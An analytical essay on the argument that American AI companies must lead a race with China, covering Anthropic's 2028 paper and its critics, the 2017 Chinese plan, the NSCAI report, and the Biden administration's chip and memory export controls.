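# The US-China AI race and the argument that American AI companies must lead

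## The argument that American AI companies must lead, and what it assumes

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading AI systems. Many American executives, officials and commentators say the two countries are in a race, and argue that the leading American AI companies must stay ahead because their lead protects the country. They use this argument to support limits on selling advanced chips to China, public help for chip factories and data centres, and light regulation of AI at home, though not all of them want all three.

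Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a fairly complete version of the argument in May 2026 in a policy paper, *2028*. It starts from the claim that AI will soon let governments repress their citizens on a scale that human enforcers could never manage, and will shift the military balance between states. Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party because the political system that produces the most capable AI will shape the rules for using it. *2028* describes two scenarios for that year. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and much of the world economy runs on them. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, Chinese firms and security agencies put them to use faster, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries. Anthropic thinks choices made in Washington in 2026 will determine which one happens.

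A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Training and running one takes compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. American companies design the best of these chips, and the US government limits China's supply through export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs stay close anyway through smuggled chips, data centres in other countries, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Chinese labs also often release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and whose safeguards users can remove. Anthropic asks the government to close the gaps in the chip controls, deter distillation and promote American AI abroad.

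Behind these requests, and behind most versions of the argument, stand five premises:

1. The United States and China are competing for the same thing.
2. Being ahead in it brings a large and lasting advantage.
3. Private American firms are the right holders of that lead.
4. Particular policies, such as chip controls, subsidies and light regulation, preserve it.
5. The gain exceeds the cost in safety, competition and diplomacy.

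Whether a lead lasts and whether a given policy preserves it are empirical questions, though much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. Whether the two countries want the same thing is also an empirical question, once that goal is specified. The claim that private firms should hold the lead is mostly a judgement about who should have power, but it also depends on how the firms behave. Weighing the benefits against the harms requires values as well as forecasts, because two people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how much risk of an AI disaster to accept in order to reduce the risk of Chinese dominance.

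### What a country can be ahead in

People who quantify the lead usually count the months it takes one country's models to match the capability of the other's. But a country can also be ahead in compute, in adoption (the spread of AI use through an economy and abroad), in military use, or in its share of the world market. David Sacks, as White House AI czar, chose market share: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." The "stack" includes everything from chips and data centres to models and technical standards.

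The quotation comes from *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, in which Kahl and Mitre count five separate races, including a race to the bottom on safety that both countries should avoid. They put the United States narrowly ahead in developing the most advanced models but in a weaker position elsewhere. American companies excel at software, for instance, while China leads in installing industrial robots. Anthropic also lists several "fronts", ranking model intelligence first, followed by domestic adoption, global distribution and the ability to keep a society stable through economic upheaval. It concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad.

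Informed accounts that agree about AI models can still disagree about which country is ahead in using them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes that China has the edge in adoption in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, his reply to Anthropic in ChinAI. Ding points out that Chinese businesses have been much slower than American ones to take up cloud computing, despite strong Chinese suppliers, and argues that the US military draws on private technology more effectively than China's does.

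Older arms races were easier to measure because people could count battleships or missiles. James Lewis, writing for the policy institute CEPA, complains that there are so many statistics about AI that people can support any story by choosing among them. He prefers to compare revenue and market share because he considers AI largely a business competition and not itself a weapon. The choice of measure also affects whether there is a single race at all. If American labs were trying to build the most intelligent machine and Beijing mainly wanted more productive factories, each could succeed without the other losing.

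### What being ahead is worth

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, grant that an American lead in AI is worth having. They compare it to a lead in any other globally competitive industry, which governments value but still weigh against other things. To justify giving it higher priority than that, supporters have to expect AI to become something extraordinary, either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, although some writers define it more strictly, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at such work.

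In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, a "decisive strategic advantage". The writer Dan Wang, quoted by Sam Roggeveen in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, describes two ways people in Silicon Valley imagine getting one. A superintelligence might cripple an enemy's military command by cyberattack, or it might improve itself so fast that the lab or state controlling it gained a scientific lead nobody could close.

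Anthropic reasons that a gap of months might grow because a lab with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements in method. Those improvements produce better models, which then do part of the research on their successors. If each round is faster than the last, a lab that starts slightly behind falls further behind. A lead might also matter well before superintelligence. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model that finds and exploits software flaws on its own, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

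The law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that the loop will keep accelerating. They expect diminishing returns, and bottlenecks in hardware and electricity that faster research does not remove. They also think knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last, because once a leader shows that a method works, competitors know what to pursue. They acknowledge that a few producers have held leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest chips. Those leads rest on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, hired researchers and access to the models. In their view, a military lead would become permanent only if the leader used it to conquer or disable its rival, or to threaten it into submission. They think anyone who means this by "winning" should tell the public so plainly.

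Ding disputes the step from a capable model to national power. His research found that earlier general-purpose technologies were adopted slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics, so he doubts Anthropic's claim that a state could field new AI capabilities within weeks. He also mocked the company's forecast of transformative AI within two years, a criticism that now looks weaker. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treats this as a reason for alarm. Still, faster progress in models does not by itself shorten the time an army or a hospital needs to reorganise around them.

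The disagreement therefore depends on how fast AI improves AI and how fast rivals copy and institutions adapt. Roggeveen adds that getting the atomic bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, when the powers were fighting for survival, but that it is less clear that coming second or third mattered as much in the Cold War. Anthropic cautions that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. If there is none, the country has to keep paying to renew its lead indefinitely.

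### Who holds the lead

Even someone who is sure that democracies should lead in AI needs a reason to leave that lead with private companies. Anthropic writes that democratically elected governments should be responsible for the rules, but the systems would belong to Anthropic and its competitors. Supporters point to results, and Anthropic credits the American position in chips to commercial innovation protected by government controls. In *Trump sees the China threat*, a Republican congressman's case for doing whatever it takes to win, Babin (2026) presents the race as depending on "smart policy, not government control". The companies also make promises about their own conduct. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told senators that AI companies have a responsibility to put national security first, and noted that Anthropic refuses to serve majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they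 operate.

However, profit and national security can conflict. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, about the smuggling of its chips. Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, warned that "profit will never come before patriotism". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, went further, saying in a statement that Nvidia's disregard for national security had "endangered America's lead in the AI race" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

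The Nvidia case does not fully apply to companies that train models, because Nvidia gains when Chinese labs buy its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI compete with those labs. Their conflict of interest comes from competing with other American companies. Ferguson (2026) distinguishes the AI race among a handful of companies from the one between two superpowers, and a company can beat its American rivals without improving the country's position against China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed rules for its pace, and asks whether the industry should police itself. A company's nationality does not remove the risk of power concentrating in one person or company, which even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, counts among the two major risks of AI, as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*.

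### Which policies preserve it

Export controls hold China back. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Subsidies and faster construction add to American capacity. Kahl and Mitre, for example, want tax credits and grants to bring AI and robotics into manufacturing. In Fox Business' *America's artificial intelligence advantage faces growing challenge from China's accelerated tech push*, a Meta executive promoted the company's data centres as a way to help win the race. Supporters of light regulation expect it to let American companies move faster. In the same report, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that a thousand or more state bills on AI could make it harder for American companies to compete abroad.

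These are separate causal claims, so evidence that chip controls slow Chinese labs is not evidence that a safety law would slow American ones. A policy may also widen the lead in one sense and narrow it in another. For example, selling chips to China raises American market share, which Sacks would count towards winning, but it also gives Chinese labs the compute that Anthropic wants to deny them.

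President Trump and Amodei agree that China must not catch up, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. But Trump has been open to selling China some Nvidia chips and opposes slowing AI down, while Amodei opposes the chip sales and wants AI to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and audits and limit how fast AI improves itself. In the Senate, members of both parties favour limits on China's access to chips, while several Republicans argue that restricting American companies too tightly would help Chinese ones, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing*.

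Some critics of chip controls also want America to stay ahead. Lewis doesn't think the controls can block a competitor, which can combine weaker chips or compensate with software, and he fears that trying to hinder China will damage American innovation. Ding worries that the controls push China to build a chip industry that later controls can't reach. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, and still can't make enough good ones. Ding's worry matters more the longer AI takes to change national power, because if the next two years are decisive, a Chinese chip industry that matures in ten will come too late to affect the outcome.

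### What the lead costs

Both sides appeal to safety. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate, while a wide lead would leave room for care. Arbel and Tokson reply that the determination to win itself undermines precautions, because it rewards speed and gives labs an excuse to neglect safety. They quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not fully match those of the people in charge of it.

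A lead in AI can improve safety only if the leading country uses some of it to slow down. Amodei proposes slowing development enough for safeguards to catch up while keeping the United States ahead, so the size of the lead limits how much slowing is possible. Ding doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes anyone safer. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong.

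Competition within the US may suffer as well. Ding cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that Anthropic's broad language about distillation could hurt other American developers if it became policy.

Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's defensive investment as a threat and responds in kind. At the extreme, a state that believed its rival was about to acquire a weapon it could not counter might strike first. China's foreign ministry has already objected to the pursuit of a lead. After Amodei's September essay, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* from the Polish broadcaster TVN24. Beijing can also retaliate by restricting exports of the rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

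Anthropic thinks China will engage more productively in talks about AI safety when the United States is far ahead. Ding answers that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation on safety, particularly if the two countries come to need devices on the chips to verify an agreement. He allows that the controls may be justified despite this harm, but wants their supporters to acknowledge it.

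## 2017 to 2021: How the idea of an AI race with China took hold

Americans began to worry in 2017 about losing an AI race to China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the race argument. That July, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

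### The Chinese plan

The State Council called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, and it wanted China to gain a first-mover advantage. Its targets, as they appear in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), covered both China's technical standing and the size of its AI industry:

| Target year | Technical standing | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
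| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications all at a world-leading level | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion at the time.

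The State Council claimed that China led the world in voice and image recognition and ranked second in AI papers and patents. But it conceded that China lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and had far too few top researchers.

Much of the plan concerns uses of AI within China, in factories, farms, hospitals, courts and care for the elderly. Some of these uses are repressive. The State Council expected AI to detect shifts in public mood early and to play an "irreplaceable role" in maintaining social stability. It also called for AI laws and ethical norms by 2025. In a short section on "military-civilian integration", it asked universities, companies and the arms industry to share AI research, and listed military command, simulation and equipment among the uses.

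### How experts and officials read it

In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) published three differing interpretations of the plan alongside their translation. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden, saw the plan as a long wish list with little on how to achieve it beyond spending money. He argued that it was not a moonshot because it lacked a single clear goal. He thought China's leaders were mostly trying to solve domestic problems, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. Still, he warned against dismissing the plan as paperwork, because officials had spent political capital on it and would put real resources behind it. Within five months the industry ministry had issued its own three-year action plan, which is available in DigiChina's *Translation*.

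Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the Chinese government's AI targets partly reflected the efforts of a science ministry that was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant. They expected private companies, which held the data and could pay for the best researchers, to drive Chinese AI. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) likewise pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

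Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, took the ambition more literally. She saw a detailed agenda with significant funding and thought China might overtake the United States.

Washington's debate moved towards Kania's reading. In November 2019, Axios' *The unanswered questions in America's AI strategy* (2019) reported that the big questions in American AI policy mostly concerned competition with adversaries, chiefly China. Officials were asking whether to keep some foreign students out of American laboratories, and whether technology companies should write software for the Pentagon.

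### Who used the race, and for what

In 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit laboratory, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". To keep pace with it, he said, his laboratory would require government funding in the billions of dollars. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker investigation that Transformer cites. The State Council's plan contains little evidence for Altman's claim. Unlike the Manhattan Project, it spreads its aims across dozens of industries and lets companies choose which technology to pursue. A secret programme would not have appeared in a public plan, but Altman was asking for the money, so it was up to him to show that one existed.

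Mark Zuckerberg cited Chinese competition as a reason to limit regulation when he testified to the Senate in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He described Chinese internet companies as "a real strategic and competitive threat". On facial recognition, he accepted that companies should ask users for special consent, but said American firms needed room to innovate or "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" working under different rules. Transformer contrasts his testimony with his jog around Tiananmen Square two years earlier, when he was courting the Chinese government. But a privacy rule might have slowed Facebook's work on recognising faces in photographs without making the United States any less secure.

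Opponents of antitrust action against large technology companies used the same argument. Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing, which an Associated Press photographer captured, included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, in case a senator proposed it. In September 2021, twelve former national security officials asked House leaders to pause a set of antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology companies, arguing that they would help China. Politico reported that all twelve had ties to the industry. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, followed this rhetoric over several years and concluded in 2023 that an occasional talking point had become an institutional position.

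Defence contractors wanted the government to spend more. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS paid for an article in The Atlantic that ranked the contest over AI alongside or above the space race. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper urged technology companies to work with the military, citing China's ambitions. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI software and services to the Pentagon, pressed for more spending. Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

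According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022. This sequence is equally consistent with companies talking up a threat for profit and with officials independently reaching the same conclusion, and Transformer acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believed what they said. A public commission that included members of both groups produced the most influential version of the case.

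### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 and received its final report in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. According to NSCAI, members of Congress from both parties nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, and President Trump's defence and commerce secretaries nominated the other three. The commissioners included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Others came from universities, research institutes and government laboratories.

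All four of those companies sell cloud computing, so it was an obvious conflict of interest for the commission to recommend that the government buy more commercial AI and pay for researchers' access to the cloud. But the commission did not ask only for what suited the largest firms. Schmidt and Work worried in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs, which is partly why the commission wanted public computing resources.

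#### The diagnosis

Schmidt and Work wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." NSCAI's *Final Report* warned that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China could lead the world in AI within a decade if trends did not change. NSCAI's *Chapter 9* acknowledged that the leading indexes of AI development still put the United States ahead, but argued that the gap was closing quickly. It cited China's advances in language processing and facial recognition, its large investments in start-ups, and its stream of respected research papers.

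The commission blamed the federal government more than American industry. Officials praised AI leadership in speeches but spent little on it, and no single office was in charge. The Pentagon still bought software through procedures designed for ships and tanks. The government also lacked people who understood the technology, which Schmidt and Work considered its greatest handicap.

Hardware was the other major worry. The United States no longer made the most advanced chips, and most of the world's supply of them came from a single plant in Taiwan, across 110 miles of water from China.

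Two of the commission's assumptions reappear in American companies' arguments today. One is that advances in AI build on themselves and give whoever moves first a significant advantage. The other is that the contest is about values, because China had already used AI for surveillance and repression and was exporting the tools. The commissioners wrote in Chapter 9 that China's achievements troubled them on security grounds only because an authoritarian party hostile to American interests ran the country.

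#### The recommendations

The commission wanted civilian spending on AI research to double every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026, according to NSCAI's *Appendix E*. It also wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research, up from about $1.5 billion, though NSCAI's *Chapter 2* cautioned that its estimates of current spending had a wide margin of error because the data were poor. The two annual targets total $40 billion, which Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment". They expected hundreds of billions in federal spending in the years ahead and dismissed "abstract criticism of industrial policy".

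The AI commission proposed roughly $35 billion to revive American chip manufacturing and research, aiming to keep the country at least two generations ahead of China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members would receive much of the money, welcomed the proposal the same day in *AI Commission Calls for Federal Investments in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Research* (2021).

The commission also recommended a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president, a Digital Service Academy to train government technologists, a one-time $8.2 billion for education, and easier access to visas and green cards for skilled immigrants. It said the military and the intelligence agencies should be "AI-ready" by 2025.

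The commission was more cautious on export controls than its tone might suggest. Congress had strengthened export controls and the screening of foreign investment in 2018. The commissioners complained in NSCAI's *Chapter 14* that the Commerce Department had yet to identify a single technology under a key provision of the new law. They wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse China most licences for high-end chipmaking tools. Van Gerven explains in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China* that this would cover equipment able to make chips at the 16-nanometre generation and below. At that point only the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, were off limits, so the proposal would have extended the restrictions to an older generation of equipment.

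For AI chips themselves, the commission recommended only targeted rules to stop their use in human rights abuses. It warned that overly broad controls could stifle American innovation, and argued that out-innovating China mattered more than holding it back. It also favoured regular talks with Beijing on emerging technology. It wanted the United States to commit publicly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and hoped Russia and China would do the same.

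#### What became policy

Congress had put several of the commission's earlier proposals into its latest defence bill before the final report appeared, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress*. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits the commission with shaping over 190 laws in 2021. Congress passed fewer than 100 laws that year, so the figure is probably a count of separate provisions.

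Congress provided the chip money in 2022 through the CHIPS and Science Act, which included $11 billion for semiconductor research, according to the president's science advisers (PCAST 2022). The commission does not deserve all the credit, because Congress had authorised a programme of chip subsidies two months before the final report. Its influence on export controls is easier to trace. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to both chipmaking tools and advanced AI chips, which went beyond what the commission had asked for. The Dutch and Japanese governments later joined the restrictions on tools. By October 2022, Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, and Tarun Chhabra, who would later testify for Anthropic, had both worked in the White House.

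The most expensive proposals fared worst. Congress did not fund the yearly doubling of civilian research, and the Pentagon's request of $1.8 billion for 2024 was far below the proposed $8 billion, even allowing for different ways of counting. The US went further than the commission's plan in restricting China's chip supply but fell short of it on domestic investment, although the commissioners had insisted that their recommendations belonged together.

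### The first objections

In 2018, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, by the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if no race existed, because it makes countries feel insecure and discourages them from cooperating. If such talk then produced a real race, developers would have reason to cut corners on safety, and the risk of conflict would grow.

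The official documents partly support the first part of this argument. The State Council justified its plan by pointing out that the major developed countries were adopting AI strategies to improve their competitiveness and security. Four years later the NSCAI justified its own strategy by citing China's plans. But both governments also had economic reasons to invest in AI. The prediction about safety is harder to test for this period. The NSCAI called for more research into making AI systems reliable, arguing that soldiers would not use weapons they could not trust. It also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it did not think a ban was in America's interest.

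In a 2019 essay for the think tank New America, Justin Sherman accepted that the competition was real and important but argued that "arms race" was the wrong name for it. According to HSToday's summary of the essay, he had two main objections to the term. It implies that one country wins everything and the other is defeated, which overlooks how much the American and Chinese AI industries depend on each other. It also treats AI as one thing, when AI covers many different technologies.

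The NSCAI's own evidence supports the first point. The commissioners described shared supply chains, research partnerships and investments, and warned that cutting these ties abruptly would be costly for Americans. They noted that 85 to 90 percent of Chinese doctoral students in technical fields stayed in the United States after graduating. But they reached a different conclusion from Sherman. They recommended "targeted disentanglement", which meant keeping most of the ties and cutting the ones that help China's military or its most sensitive industries. Mutual dependence can also give one country leverage over the other. Chipmaking tools were worth controlling because China needed to get them from abroad.

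Sherman's second point was stronger in 2019 than it is now. Triolo and Webster had similarly observed that a Chinese company with superb language software for Chinese users might not be able to sell it in other languages. Today a single frontier model works in many languages and can write code, analyse images and help with research, so it makes more sense to speak of one country being ahead in models. But using them in factories, hospitals and armies still poses different problems in each setting.

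The hawks disputed the claim that the two countries were mainly business competitors. They cited China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which it intended to share advances in AI between companies and the armed forces. Kania pointed to passages in the 2017 plan that call for regular channels between universities, companies and the arms industry. If those channels worked, a joint laboratory or an investment in a Chinese start-up could help the Chinese military even if its purpose was commercial. The NSCAI therefore wanted closer vetting of visiting researchers with ties to military institutions.

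This is a better reason to look closely at particular partners and technologies than to treat every Chinese advance in AI as a military one. The plan shows what the State Council wanted, and much of its section on fusion consists of instructions to "encourage" and "promote". Kania herself cautioned that adapting civilian breakthroughs for military use might not be straightforward. The United States was also trying to bring its technology companies and military closer together, though the NSCAI rejected the Chinese model. If Ding is right that the United States does this better than China, fusion has so far given China less of an advantage than the hawks feared.

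## 2022 to January 2025: Chip controls and chip subsidies under Biden

The Biden administration acted on the idea of an AI race by trying to limit the compute available to Chinese AI developers. Between October 2022 and January 2025, it issued rules restricting first chips and chipmaking tools and then memory, and finally issued a rule to license the trade in AI chips worldwide. Congress also agreed to pay companies to build chip factories in the United States.

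### Why chips became the point of pressure

AI methods and software are easy to copy, but very few companies can make advanced chips, and those companies depend on suppliers that are just as hard to replace.

| Stage | Leading companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States (Siemens is German) |
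| Making the processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

ASML alone sells the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips, and China already couldn't buy them.

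TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so an ordinary American export rule would not cover a shipment from there to Shanghai. The US government instead used its foreign direct product rules, which apply American law to goods made abroad with certain American technology or software. TSMC cannot make advanced chips without American tools, so the rules can cover its chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that conventional controls would do too little because many supercomputer parts based on American technology come from other countries.

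### From a relative lead to the largest possible one

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced the change of strategy on 16 September 2022 in a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had founded to continue the NSCAI's work. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described the old policy as a "sliding scale" that kept the United States a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

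Under the old policy, American companies could sell China better chips each year as long as they had even better ones at home. Sullivan's new standard ended that policy and went further than the NSCAI, which had accepted a lead of two generations.

Sullivan gave two reasons why a two-generation lead was no longer enough. He said that advanced chips were "foundational", in that many other technologies depend on them, and that the sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could wear down an adversary's army over time. He claimed that Russia had resorted to using dishwasher chips in its military equipment. Neither reason quite explains the change. An expectation that AI would become decisive within a few years would be a better reason, because every delay imposed on China might then matter.

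Some of the officials involved may have thought this way. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the controls to people who had worked together at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the White House science office. They included Tarun Chhabra; Ben Buchanan, later Biden's adviser on AI; and Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford. In The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke also write that the controls were reportedly motivated in part by the goal of reaching AGI first. The two accounts are not independent, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper on which Transformer based much of its article.

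The timing suggests that concern about AGI influenced the later rules more than the first ones. The October 2022 controls came out the month before ChatGPT, and according to Transformer, concern about AGI spread among senior officials after ChatGPT's release. By January 2025, Axios was reporting that every background conversation with Biden's top officials returned to the subject of China.

### The October 2022 rule

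Senior officials hailed the rule of 7 October 2022 as a paradigm shift, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022). Earlier controls had mostly applied to named organisations or to sales that the exporter knew would serve a military purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion made it too hard to tell which goods would end up in weapons. The new rule therefore covered the whole country, and the bureau expected to refuse most licence applications.

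To justify the controls, the bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. The bureau also cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, but its justification did not depend on AGI.

A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. To get the score, exporters multiplied the trillions of operations the chip could perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip doing 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scored 4,800. Connection speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips, which constantly have to share their results.

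The bureau also restricted parts for large Chinese supercomputers and tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations. Most were supercomputing centres, universities and chip companies, but the list also included the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

For chipmaking, the rule required a licence to supply any item under American jurisdiction, however ordinary, to a Chinese factory that made any of the following:

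- logic chips at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors
- flash memory with 128 or more layers
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below

Lower nanometre figures mean more advanced chips. The limit for logic chips was close to the one the NSCAI had suggested for chipmaking tools. The bureau also restricted parts for Chinese companies trying to build their own chipmaking equipment. It made an exception for factories in China owned by companies from the US or allied countries, such as Samsung's and SK Hynix's large memory plants, and would consider their applications case by case.

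The limits on people took effect within days. American citizens, permanent residents and companies needed a licence to help these factories, even to service a non-American machine. American toolmakers quickly withdrew their engineers from YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory.

### How Nvidia designed around the first limits

Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives a score of 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. Its connections run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the other limit, which suggests that officials set the thresholds with the A100 in mind. Its much faster successor, the H100, exceeded both limits.

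A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed the connections and left the processing power unchanged. It sold the resulting chips, the A800 and H800, in China.

| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed (GB/s) | Score per mm² | Licence needed for China from 2022? | From 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
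| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | about 19 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | about 19 | No | Yes |

Slower connections made it less efficient to train a model across many chips, but Chinese companies could still buy the full processing power of Nvidia's best products. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) stopped using connection speed as a test. It instead required a licence for any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more on a measure it now called total processing performance. This rule covered both the A800 and the H800.

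The bureau also added a test for performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this test, a company could avoid the controls by selling several smaller chips for the buyer to combine, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. A chip scoring at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. If Nvidia had cut the A100 in half, each half would have scored 2,496, well under 4,800, but would still have needed a licence because its density would have been about 6.0.

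A second tier covered somewhat weaker chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, it included chips scoring from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips scoring at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Officials said chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. For chips in this tier, companies could notify the government before shipping instead of applying for a full licence.

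The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to many countries from which chips might reach China, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Companies headquartered in China now needed a licence wherever they bought the chips.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored about 2,370 with a density of 2.9, just below the second tier. Because the thresholds are published, chip designers know exactly what they may still build. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around the limit and it let China do AI, she would control it the next day. But the government had taken about a year to close the gap that allowed sales of the A800.

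### December 2024: memory

An AI processor's performance depends on how fast its memory can supply data. High-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM chips mounted beside the processor, moves data to and from the processor much faster than ordinary memory does. Chinese companies such as Huawei could design AI processors, but they relied on South Korean companies for the best memory.

On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. The restriction covered stacks that transfer more than two gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every high-bandwidth stack then in production. A foreign direct product rule extended it to Samsung and SK Hynix. Memory already packaged with a permitted processor was exempt, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 in China.

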